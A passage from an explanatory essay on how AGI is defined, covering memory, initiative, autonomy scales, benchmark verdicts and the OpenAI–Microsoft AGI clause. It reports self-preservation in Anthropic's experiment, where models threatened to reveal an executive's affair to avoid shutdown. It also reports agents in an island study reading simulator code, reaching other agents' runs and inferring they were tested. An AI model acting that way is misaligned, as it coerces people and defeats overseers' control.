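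Molaison's case is weaker evidence than it seems that a model could be AGI without learning on its own. He could still learn to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over several days without remembering that he had practised, so his brain was still changing. He also needed care for the rest of his life. If AGI means having the reasoning abilities of an ordinary person, his case suggests that lasting memory isn't necessary. If it means being able to do most people's jobs, he would not have met the definition, and neither would a model that could no longer work from its notes after a month.

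### What would settle it

An experiment could test whether an AI system with a frozen network can learn a new job by keeping notes. Researchers would create a workplace that no training text describes, with its own products, software, customers and office habits. Human newcomers and the AI system would start with the same manuals and work there for six months. The system could keep any notes, but its engineers could not alter the harness or the weights. Judges would grade everyone's work each week without knowing who did it.

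The grades in the first week would mostly measure what the newcomers and the system brought with them, and the rise after that would measure learning. To check that experience was responsible, researchers could run a second copy of the system and delete its notes every evening. They could also give the first copy's notes to a fresh copy at the end. If the fresh copy did just as well, everything the system had learned would be in the files and could be passed on overnight, which people can't do with six months of experience.

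Under Chollet's definition, the test would need a further stage in a second invented workplace, to show whether the system could learn jobs in general or only the first one. If the system improved for three weeks and then stopped, because its notes had grown too long to use or because the remaining skills couldn't be put into words, that would support the critics. If it kept pace with the newcomers in both workplaces, the critics would be wrong on the empirical question. Anyone who still said the system hadn't really learned, because its weights hadn't changed since the first day, would be disagreeing about what "learned" means.

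## Does general intelligence require acting unprompted?

A newcomer in that invented workplace would probably do some things nobody had asked for. She might notice that a supplier was charging twice for every delivery and decide to get the money back. Many people expect a general intelligence to act unprompted like this and doubt that a language model can, because the network computes only when software sends it text. After finishing a reply, it does nothing until more text arrives.

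On Daily Nous, Will Conner describes the view that any generally intelligent system, biological or not, must be able to apply what it knows in one field to another, set itself new goals when it meets something new, and adjust its approach as it pursues them. If that is right, he says, language models aren't generally intelligent now and can't become so even in principle, because they lack agency and autonomy. He calls this a plausible position that some experts hold, and admits he isn't an expert himself. The "in principle" conclusion requires that no training or added software could enable a language model to form goals. People can check that claim, and the fact that chatbots wait for their users isn't enough to establish it.

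Some definitions of AGI require a system to act unprompted, so a model that only answered questions would not meet them, however good its answers were. Toner's collection includes two such definitions, OpenAI's charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems", and Pennachin and Goertzel's, which describes a program that "controls itself autonomously". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) sorts AI into four levels of autonomy. The top level is for systems that act independently on intrinsic motivation, and the paper's examples are "humans, AGI". It places GPT-2 two levels lower, with image classifiers.

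*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) attaches numbers to such labels, including a score for autonomy. Scripted automation, at the bottom of the scale, scores at least 0.95 on its own workflows, while an agent built on a language model needs only 0.5 on its tasks to reach the next level. Simple machines can also work without supervision, so a high autonomy score is evidence of intelligence only if the work is hard.

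### Four kinds of initiative

People use "initiative" for several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. Take a woman who runs a village shop:

- Starting. She opens the shop at eight without anyone telling her to. For a software agent, this is the question of what triggers a run.
- Choosing sub-goals. When sales fall, she decides to find out which customers have stopped coming, as a step towards keeping the shop open.
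- Choosing final goals. One day she decides that she would rather run a café, for its own sake.
- Persisting. She works on the café for two years, through a refused loan and a flood.

Definitions of AGI differ in how much self-direction they require. "Highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter probably means that a system can finish its work without supervision, which takes sub-goals and persistence. It probably doesn't require starting work unprompted, since most paid work begins with somebody's request, and we don't usually think a plumber less intelligent because she waits for a call. Pennachin and Goertzel describe a program with its own worries and feelings, which would presumably need final goals too. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* quotes a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which leaves open who chooses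 the goals.

Current agents plainly choose sub-goals. In ARC Prize's maze game, for example, Astra decided for itself which programs to write.

Final goals are more contentious. One commenter on Daily Nous mentioned reports of models trying to blackmail users or change their own programming, and asked why those weren't cases of agency. Another, called "Not so fast", said they knew of no such experiments, only of credulous journalists. They argued that a chatbot that produces the words "Free me!" hasn't changed its goals, and that the chatbots in question never ignored their users or started conversations with people who weren't there.

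In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it gave models control of an invented company's email. Some threatened to reveal an executive's affair when he planned to shut them down. Nobody had suggested blackmail, so the models chose it as a means. But the researchers had built the situation to provoke them, and in many versions had also instructed them to pursue a goal that the shutdown would keep them from achieving. The experiment is good evidence that the models adopted a sub-goal nobody wanted, but much weaker evidence that they had final goals of their own.

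### An oracle that only answers

In a *Nature* comment, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks credit today's models with general intelligence. In the passage that Conner quotes, they grant that models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do", and that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, because a system like the Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. The two are easy to confuse because people have both, and autonomy does matter for moral responsibility. Johnson reports their view that AI systems are becoming more autonomous, which makes responsible design urgent but doesn't make the systems more intelligent.

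Conner replies that none of this answers the objection. People have both intelligence and autonomy, but that doesn't show that either can exist without the other. Chen and his co-authors also deny that autonomy is *constitutive* of intelligence, but the claim was that it is *necessary*. Fire, for example, needs oxygen but isn't made of it. Conner's complaint about the alien on the radio also seems to apply to the oracle.

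The oracle example is stronger than Conner allows, though. Someone can describe a new situation to the oracle and ask what would be worth doing, then how to do it, then what to try after the first step fails. An oracle that can answer any question well, as Chen and his co-authors describe, would answer these well too. It could therefore work out suitable goals for novel situations and adapt its plans, which is most of what Conner requires. A short program that repeatedly put these questions to the oracle and carried out the answers would turn it into an agent, while contributing little except the questions.

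One weakness in this argument is that whoever describes a situation to the oracle has already noticed that it is worth describing. In the village shop, noticing that the regulars had stopped coming was a large part of the work. The program would therefore have to connect the oracle to an inbox or a camera and let it decide where to look. Another weakness is that suggesting a goal isn't the same as having one, since a travel agent can recommend Lisbon without wanting to go there. But requiring a general intelligence to want things in that sense comes close to requiring feelings, which most definitions of AGI leave out.

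The program may also be harder to write than it sounds. According to Todd, people often say that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and needs only scaffolding (a harness) to turn it into an agent. He thinks some of the gaps are in raw skills. Even if they weren't, he says, the right scaffolding is a big part of the challenge, and there is no AGI until somebody has built it. His examples of the gaps, from before Astra's release, include managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate your bathroom.

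### A separate scale for autonomy

Researchers at Google DeepMind avoid the argument by measuring autonomy and capability separately. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out a framework called "Levels of AGI", which grades a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" the 99th. A second scale describes how people and the system divide the work, and the last column gives the general AI that they think is likely to make each arrangement practical:

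| Autonomy level | Who does what | Level of general AI that likely unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | – |
| 1. Tool | The person is in full control and hands over small chores | – (narrow AI is enough) |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Competent AGI |
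| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI fits many earlier definitions of AGI best, so on their scheme a system would usually count as AGI well before anyone could sensibly leave it to run itself. Capability "unlocks" greater autonomy but doesn't determine how much a system has, because designers and users choose how much to hand over and might never let an AGI act alone. For the same reason, Morris and colleagues would judge a system by its potential, not its deployment. They fault the charter's definition because economic value seems to require that somebody put the system to work.

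"Levels of AGI" requires some initiative, because it treats learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help as prerequisites for generality. An assistant that asks which of two Mr Smiths should get a letter is doing something its user didn't request, and a system that never asked such questions would fall short of AGI by that standard.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates capability from autonomy more sharply. It describes how a developer could run the same agent, with the same model, tools, environment and user request, at five levels of autonomy, which depend on how much the user has to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers a scale by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that measures breadth as well as autonomy. Its lowest level is a system that does a single task and its highest is one that does all tasks without oversight, so a fully autonomous system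 on that scale is general by definition.

### The same model with a timer

Suppose a model matches skilled adults at every typed task but only responds when prompted. An engineer then adds a scheduled job that sends the model its notes, its inbox and the word "Begin" every hour. The job changes neither the weights nor the probabilities the network would compute for a given text. If a general intelligence has to start its own runs, adding one line of configuration has turned a non-AGI into an AGI, and deleting the line would turn it back. Few people would apply this reasoning to humans and say that someone's general intelligence depends on whether they wake up on their own or need an alarm clock.

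A timer that prompts a language model would let it act without waiting for a user, but would not add any ability to reason, plan or learn. Someone who thinks AGI must act unprompted could reply that "AGI" describes the whole system, and that a car without a starter motor won't get you to work. That is a fair point about usefulness, since a starter motor makes a car usable, but it does so without adding horsepower.

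The timer shows how the model behaves when nobody has given it a task. Suppose two models have identical timers, and one replies "How can I help?" every hour for a year, while the other reads the inbox, finds that a customer's parcel went to the wrong address and arranges a replacement. Since the timers are identical, the second model's initiative must come from its weights or its instructions.

Some AI agents already run on timers. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, software called OpenClaw typically wakes each agent every four hours or more, and the agent decides whether to post. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a timer woke each agent every 20 minutes, about 400 times in a week, and the agent had to follow the same seven steps each time. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts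 when its user has been away for half an hour. Without being given a task, it chooses from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, and its rules forbid payments, publishing and destructive changes. Making an agent start without a prompt is relatively easy, but in both the experiment and GenericAgent, people had set the larger goals beforehand.

Moltbook also showed how easily observers mistake a person's initiative for a machine's. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and to be publishing manifestos against humanity. But about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed, and a security hole let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous posting from human prompting. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided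 the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take one hour, scores about 0.25. Li took a score below 0.5 (15.3% of agents) as a sign that a timer triggered the posts, and a score above 1 (54.8%) as a sign of human prompting. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that clockwork regularity indicates automation but denies that irregular posting proves a person was involved. An agent may post irregularly because it responds to mentions, retries after errors, decides not to post, or runs on a laptop that somebody has closed. A more serious problem with using the method to detect initiative is that Li calls a run "autonomous" if a timer started it, whereas people who post when they have something to say do so at irregular hours. An agent that set its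 own alarms for when it expected something worth reading would also post irregularly, so Li's method would make it look as if a person controlled it.

### Where a goal comes from

People don't act without prompts either. Hunger, cold, a crying child and the calendar prompt them all day. In the 1950s, researchers at McGill University paid students $20 a day to lie in a small room wearing cuffs over their hands and goggles that let in only blurred light. Few stayed longer than two or three days. Many couldn't follow a line of thought, and some hallucinated. People evidently need a steady supply of input to direct themselves, and a language model gets that input only if the software running it provides it.

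The students' brains kept working in that room, while a network computes nothing between calls. This difference may matter for consciousness, but it seems less likely to matter for initiative, because an engineer can remove the gaps by calling the network again as soon as it stops.

A strict requirement that an agent's goals originate with the agent would exclude people as well as models whose goals are typed in by users. The shopkeeper may want a café because her grandmother had one, and she enjoys company partly because it helped her ancestors survive. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) make the same point about software in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, writing that no agent is absolutely open-ended because its architecture, objectives and environment always constrain it.

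A looser version of the requirement is that a system's goal must reflect its lasting tendencies and not just the latest request. A model might meet that condition, since training gave it tendencies much as genes and upbringing give people theirs. Critics can object that developers instil these tendencies on purpose, but parents do this too, and a daughter raised to take over the family firm is no less intelligent for it.

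Conner's own wording avoids the problem, because he asks for goals formed "in response to novel situations". An observer can judge whether a goal suits an unforeseen situation without tracing where the goal came from.

### Agents with nothing to do

Most agent software is designed for tasks that somebody supplies, as *Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model-Driven AI Systems* (2026) points out, but a few researchers have run agents without one. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles a run. Each cycle's final response went into the next cycle as a private note. The models could store memories and send messages to a human operator, and their instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want".

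None of the agents sat idle in the 18 runs. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent read up on how ants find food, invented an algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that marks dangerous routes, and wrote a program to test it. Unable to run the program, it found four bugs by working through the code. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent, for example, predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven, the agents philosophised about their own nature. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running past the end of its session.

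These results show less initiative than the title suggests. The instructions described an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that "must proactively choose what to explore", which is a vague task. The operator's replies also steered some runs. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator told it the point was unguided exploration. Szeider set a low temperature, which reduces the randomness in the choice of each token. This may account for some of the consistency between runs, although Grok 4 ran at temperature zero and still behaved in three different ways. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from the training data.

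Training data seemed to shape the agent that Nachkov and colleagues built around Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When they let it set its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for spotting square numbers, which are standard exercises in a beginners' programming course. It sometimes repeated a task because it hadn't recorded finishing it, and it didn't look through nearby files unless its instructions encouraged that. The researchers suspect that the model had never been trained to invent tasks, and they expect such training to help.

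*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave a Claude 4 model only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact with another copy of itself. The conversations tended towards what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss attractor", in which the copies made claims about consciousness.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with several companies' models, in which an AI judge sorted the dialogues into six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and symbolic messages. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached these last two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there, while others didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, which is a reason for some caution. In any case, each message in such a dialogue prompts the next one,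 and settling permanently into one mood is nearly the opposite of forming new goals in new situations.

The most informative experiment so far lasted much longer. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score or goal. The agents perceived the island as text and moved a body by typing commands. Every hour the software restored the island and cleared the agent's context but kept its notes.

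The agents stacked towers, climbed, bowled the rock at cubes and tested how thrown objects move. One laid out a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, choosing shapes that were missing from its list. Another checked its record of 50 juggling catches, decided they were too quick to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Six discovered that a block flies much higher if the thrower is jumping. The researchers hadn't known about this effect, because the AI tool that wrote the simulator had added it without being asked. When the researchers later gave the agents tasks, notes from the 30 hours usually helped. Agents with notes got an average of 10.3 objects to the top of the highest hill in an hour, compared with 3.5 for agents without notes.

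These are final goals of a sort, since building a heart out of cubes served no further purpose. But the researchers had encouraged them. They gave each agent a file describing it as naturally curious and easily bored, and whenever an agent stopped, the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." To test the file's effect, they ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents had the file but did far fewer kinds of things. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time tidying their notes and resting. So in this experiment the choice of model mattered more than the description of its character, although all the agents received the message about doing what they wanted.

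Persistence was the weakest of the four kinds of initiative. The agents often announced that they had finished and waited for a user. After a few hours without a reset, they became less active and fell into loops, so Cloos and colleagues cleared the agents' context every hour. Some agents answered each in a series of automatic messages with only a full stop.

The agents took their most striking initiative in early runs, before the researchers had sealed off the islands. Some agents read the simulator's source code, and some found other agents' runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the names of the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and took notes on what it might be testing. Nobody had asked them to do any of this, and their actions suited a situation the researchers hadn't foreseen.

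### Events outside the job description

Researchers could test Conner's condition more directly by checking whether a system that is busy with one task notices that a situation calls for a new goal. They could give AI systems and human newcomers the same dull job, such as processing invoices, and arrange events that the job description doesn't mention. For example, a supplier's bank details might change the day before a large payment, or a customer's message about a refund might hint that she is in danger. Judges who didn't know which participants were human would record who noticed, what they decided to do and whether they were still pursuing it a week later. Participants would lose marks for raising the alarm over harmless events.

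The AI system would need several versions: one that runs only when an invoice arrives, one that also wakes every hour, and one that sets its own alarms. If the version that ran only for invoices did as well as the newcomers, having to wait for a call would not prevent a system from forming goals. If the system did well only when its instructions told it to look out for anything unusual, much of the credit would belong to whoever wrote that instruction, and the result would support Conner's claim about language models. Neither result would matter to people who would call a pure oracle AGI.

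A poor result would be hard to interpret, because companies train assistants to do what users ask. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken human oversight. A model that spotted the new bank details and said nothing might have learned in training not to interfere. The researchers should therefore tell half of the AI systems plainly that they may act on their own judgment. They should tell half of the newcomers the same, since people in most offices also learn quickly not to interfere with other people's invoices.

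## How the choice of definition changes the verdict

Two judges could agree about everything the AI system did in the invoice experiment and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because only one of them requires initiative. People disagree about existing systems in the same way. GPT-6 Astra is a good one to examine because Brockman and Huang made their September announcements about it and testers have published many results on it.

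### Astra under the main definitions

Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of 2023 "Emerging" on Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale, one level below "Competent AGI", which matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Todd notes that a 2025 update left them there. For Astra, a later model, the AGI Society says OpenAI's figures include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are shares of tasks completed, so they don't measure Astra against the median skilled adult. Very few mathematicians could get near 97.6% on FrontierMath, while a good office worker might well beat 72.6% at operating a computer. Astra's level therefore depends on how much of the task list looks like mathematics, and Morris and colleagues described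 what a good list would need but didn't supply one.

Besides autonomy, OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Todd, writing before Astra, took this to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and thought AI clearly fell short. But "most" could also mean just over half of all paid work by value, which is a much easier target. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, had a harder target in mind. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". If he is right, Astra does not meet Hassabis's definition, which requires all the cognitive capabilities that people have. Such failures would hardly matter under the charter, because employers rarely pay for things that eight-year-olds can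 do.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which gives the most exact of the well-known definitions, defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed" a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of their mental abilities. To measure this, the paper adapts human tests of ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 was close to the human level on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but far below it on memory, speed, vision and hearing.

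The published scores appear to stop at GPT-5, so we don't know how Astra would score. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach human level on every ability. He also suspected that scoring 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the abilities that matter are hard to test.

The consulting firm Forrester gave its verdict on Astra in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its analysts applied criteria they had published in August 2025, before Astra existed: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. They credited Astra with building tools, because it wrote its own program libraries in the middle of a game, and with learning new skills, though only within one session. They called collaboration "the thin leg", because current models can clarify a goal through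 conversation but can't adapt to a colleague over months.

Forrester deserves some credit for writing its criteria down in advance. But its lowest stage of AGI is a system that works "within a specific domain under close supervision", roughly what the AGI circle of the 2000s called narrow AI. Its analysts also accuse Marcus of shifting from the ten abilities he helped define to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, but the bet came ten months earlier.

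The AGI Society collected the tests that researchers have proposed over the years and set Astra's results beside them. It found no generally accepted test. The evidence it lists for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test comes from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a system to originate something its designers can't account for. On a lenient reading it may now be too easy, since engineers can't account for most of what a large network does. The collection also includes the Coffee Test, suggested by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra has no hands, so it fails unless it can control a robot, and then the robot's quality affects the result.

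### Which people, which tasks, which tools

Most of these differences come from choices that the definitions leave open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

For specialised work, the verdict depends heavily on which people the system is compared with. Suppose one adult in a thousand can read Hungarian, and a system translates Hungarian contracts badly. It still beats the 99.9% of adults who can't translate them, though it may be worse than every professional translator. Todd thinks the comparison with a randomly chosen person is uninteresting because nobody hires a random person to translate contracts.

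Comparing a system with the median skilled adult, though, means comparing it with a translator on translation, a bookkeeper on accounts and a chemist on chemistry. No single person matches most of them, so no human being would be a Competent AGI by this standard. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who credited language models with general intelligence in *Nature*, started from the premise that ordinary people have it. Much of the difference between their "yes" and the DeepMind rating of "Emerging" comes from whether the comparison is with ordinary or skilled people.

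The list of tasks can change the answer even when the wording hardly changes. Aguilera Briones mentions a survey of AI researchers who gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave even odds of the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation, only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Most forecasters would now give much earlier dates for both, but the 69-year gap came from the wording of the questions.

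Tools affect how well both models and people perform. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that people vary just as much, since a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable again with Mathematica. The reader concluded that any definition relative to human ability is arbitrary, but we can avoid this by stating which tools the model and the people may use, as exam boards do with calculators. Very few announcements about AGI do so.

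### Average or minimum

Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities make another choice easy to see. Their total is an average, while "match or exceed" a well-educated adult sounds like a condition on every ability. Here are three invented systems, with 100% as the human level:

| System | Storing long-term memories | Each of the other nine abilities | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
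| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |

System A has the best average and the worst minimum. A headline reporting only its average would make it seem close to AGI, yet it could not remember what it had learned the day before. System C has the same total as GPT-5 but a very different profile, since GPT-5 scored near the top on some abilities and far lower on others.

The average also depends on how we divide the mind into abilities. Three of the ten abilities concern memory. If we merged them into one, leaving eight abilities, system A would score two-thirds on memory. Its average would rise from 90% to about 96% without any change in what it can do.

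An average makes sense if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and a minimum makes sense if the work needs all of them at once. A family doctor needs knowledge, hearing and a memory of last month's appointment. Extra knowledge can't replace the memory, but notes might. If the harness gives system A a good file of notes, its memory score rises above zero, so whether to allow tools affects the choice between an average and a minimum.

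A test based on the minimum score can easily be too strict. Suppose people's scores on the ten abilities follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and we require a score at or above the median on all ten. Only one adult in eleven would pass. If the abilities were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would. So if most people are to count as generally intelligent, a test that uses the minimum has to set the required score for each ability well below the median.

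### One claim and six answers

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones applied several kinds of definition to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed this claim from arguments made from 2023 to 2025, rather than quoting any one person, and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Answer to the claim | Reason |
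|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can be yes | Holds if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Undecided | No evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy |
| Levels of capability | No, "Emerging" | The systems had not reached the "Competent" level |
| Profile of human abilities | No | Serious gaps, above all in long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning skills | No | The best competition entry solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
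| No threshold at all | Declines to answer | Intelligence depends on what people value |

The claim that a model is AGI because it outperforms a "well-educated adult" at many tasks gets its force from that phrase. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but they require a system to match the adult across the whole range of abilities. The claim requires success only at many tasks, and whoever makes the claim picks them. Listeners can therefore mistake success at those tasks for evidence that the model meets the broader standard.

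Aguilera Briones also scored each kind of definition as low, partial or high on five questions, such as whether people could turn it into a test and whether it specifies whom to compare with. None got the top mark on all five. The performance definition, the only one that could yield a "yes", got the lowest mark on four of the five. These scores are a useful warning, but one person chose the definitions, wrote the claim and gave the marks. Aguilera Briones accepts that independent raters still need to try the method.

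A supporter of the claim can answer that the strict definitions are unreasonable, because a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also have to solve odd little puzzles. Aguilera Briones doesn't reject this answer, but points out that it defends a choice of definition, so people should argue for that choice openly.

Some of the table is already out of date. A year after the 24% entry, the best competition system solved 91.25% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Astra came close to a perfect score on the harder test that followed. ARC Prize still denies that this proves AGI, but the reason given in the fifth row no longer applies. This matters for the paper's broader thesis that more evidence about capabilities can't be expected to end the disagreement. People disagree because current systems meet some definitions and miss others. Nobody argued about whether Deep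 Blue was AGI, since it missed all of them. If a future system met every performance definition on every reasonable choice of people, tasks and tools, there would be little left to argue about except understanding and consciousness.

### General over what?

The computer scientist Julian Togelius argues in his short book *Artificial General Intelligence*, as one of its main points, that nobody can define the term. In the blog post *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) considers the obvious definition, a system that can do everything, and asks what "everything" means.

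The "general" in AGI can't mean every possible task. Suppose the task is to predict the last of three coin tosses from the first two. Any rule will be right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences, because each opening pair is followed once by heads and once by tails. The same holds for longer sequences, and the "no free lunch" theorems prove more general versions of the result. Averaged over all possible worlds, no learner is better than any other, so a learner does well only if it suits the worlds it encounters.

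So when people call a system general, they have some range of tasks in mind and some idea of how much each task counts. In symbols, a system's score is

G = Σ p(T) · s(T)

where s(T) is how well the system does task T and p(T) is the weight of that task. Imagine a system that succeeds at 90% of short typed tasks, 30% of projects lasting a month and 5% of physical tasks, and a person who succeeds at 70% of each. If the weights are 80%, 15% and 5%, the system scores about 77% and beats the person. If they are 40%, 30% and 30%, it scores 46.5% and loses badly.

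Legg and Hutter, whose 2007 definition refers to "a wide range of environments", proposed a way to choose the weights without reference to people. They measure an environment's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it and halve the weight for each extra bit, so the simplest environments count most. But nobody can calculate those lengths in general, a problem Chollet's formula shares, and the weights also depend on the programming language.

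The more common solution is to use the tasks that people do. Todd argues that an AI with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool that makes workers more productive, as other technologies do, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. That would explain why the range of human tasks is worth singling out, but not how to weigh a month-long project against a typed question.

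### Do the abilities go together?

The choice of tasks would matter much less if a system that was good at one kind of task were always good at the others. Psychologists find something like this in people, whose scores on different mental tests share a common factor that typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for the same pattern among language models and points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities.

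He treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as if they were people taking a test, and 14 benchmarks as the test's parts. Many scores were missing, so most of his calculations use fewer of each. On five benchmarks that covered knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, 19 models had complete results, and one factor explained 90% of the variation. He then split the models by release date and used four benchmarks:

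| Period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last two columns are closely related. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the share that one factor explains is

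[1 + (K − 1) r] / K

Four tests with a correlation of 0.90 give 92.5%, almost exactly what Krakauer found. Four completely unrelated tests would still give 25%, so the baseline isn't zero.

Krakauer suggests that general ability peaked while companies were mostly making models bigger, which improved everything together, and began to split when reasoning models arrived. He sees signs of a second factor that separates deep search, at which reasoning models excel, from broad recall. That would fit Kaplan's finding that reinforcement learning raised capability scores while predictive loss stayed the same.

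The evidence for the break-up is weak, as Krakauer acknowledges, because the last group has only four models. With two models, one factor always explains 100% of the variation, since there is only one difference between them. With four models, random scores would give roughly 60% on average, so 64% is about what chance would produce. Tests that have become too easy could also cause the break-up. Once nearly every model gets close to full marks, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across tests.

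There is also reason to distrust the 92% figure. Later models are better at nearly everything, so their abilities correlate much as vocabulary and shoe size do in children aged four to sixteen, because both increase with age. Models also train on much the same text. Krakauer discusses both problems and mentions a larger study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a common factor of about 66% among 591 models and preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence.

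Krakauer concludes that AI models show general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms". This is one more definition under which the answer is yes, but it describes a group of models. A common factor means that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at others, and this would be true even if all of them performed badly. We therefore can't use it to decide whether Astra is AGI. It could help us judge how much the choice of tasks matters, because the stronger the factor is among future models, the more closely the verdicts of different definitions would agree.

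### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, and Willison remarks that a contract needs something more concrete.

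In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as a condition added to the definition in OpenAI's charter. If profit was the only condition, a system that was brilliant at placing advertisements but did nothing else could have counted as AGI. If both conditions applied, a narrow system could not have qualified, but a system that did every job as well as people might still have failed, because competitors could have driven its price down. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

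Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. It stood to gain from deciding early, since that would have ended or weakened Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft was reportedly worried about exactly this. The new agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced that month gave the power of verification to an independent panel of experts. A good deal still depended on the panel:

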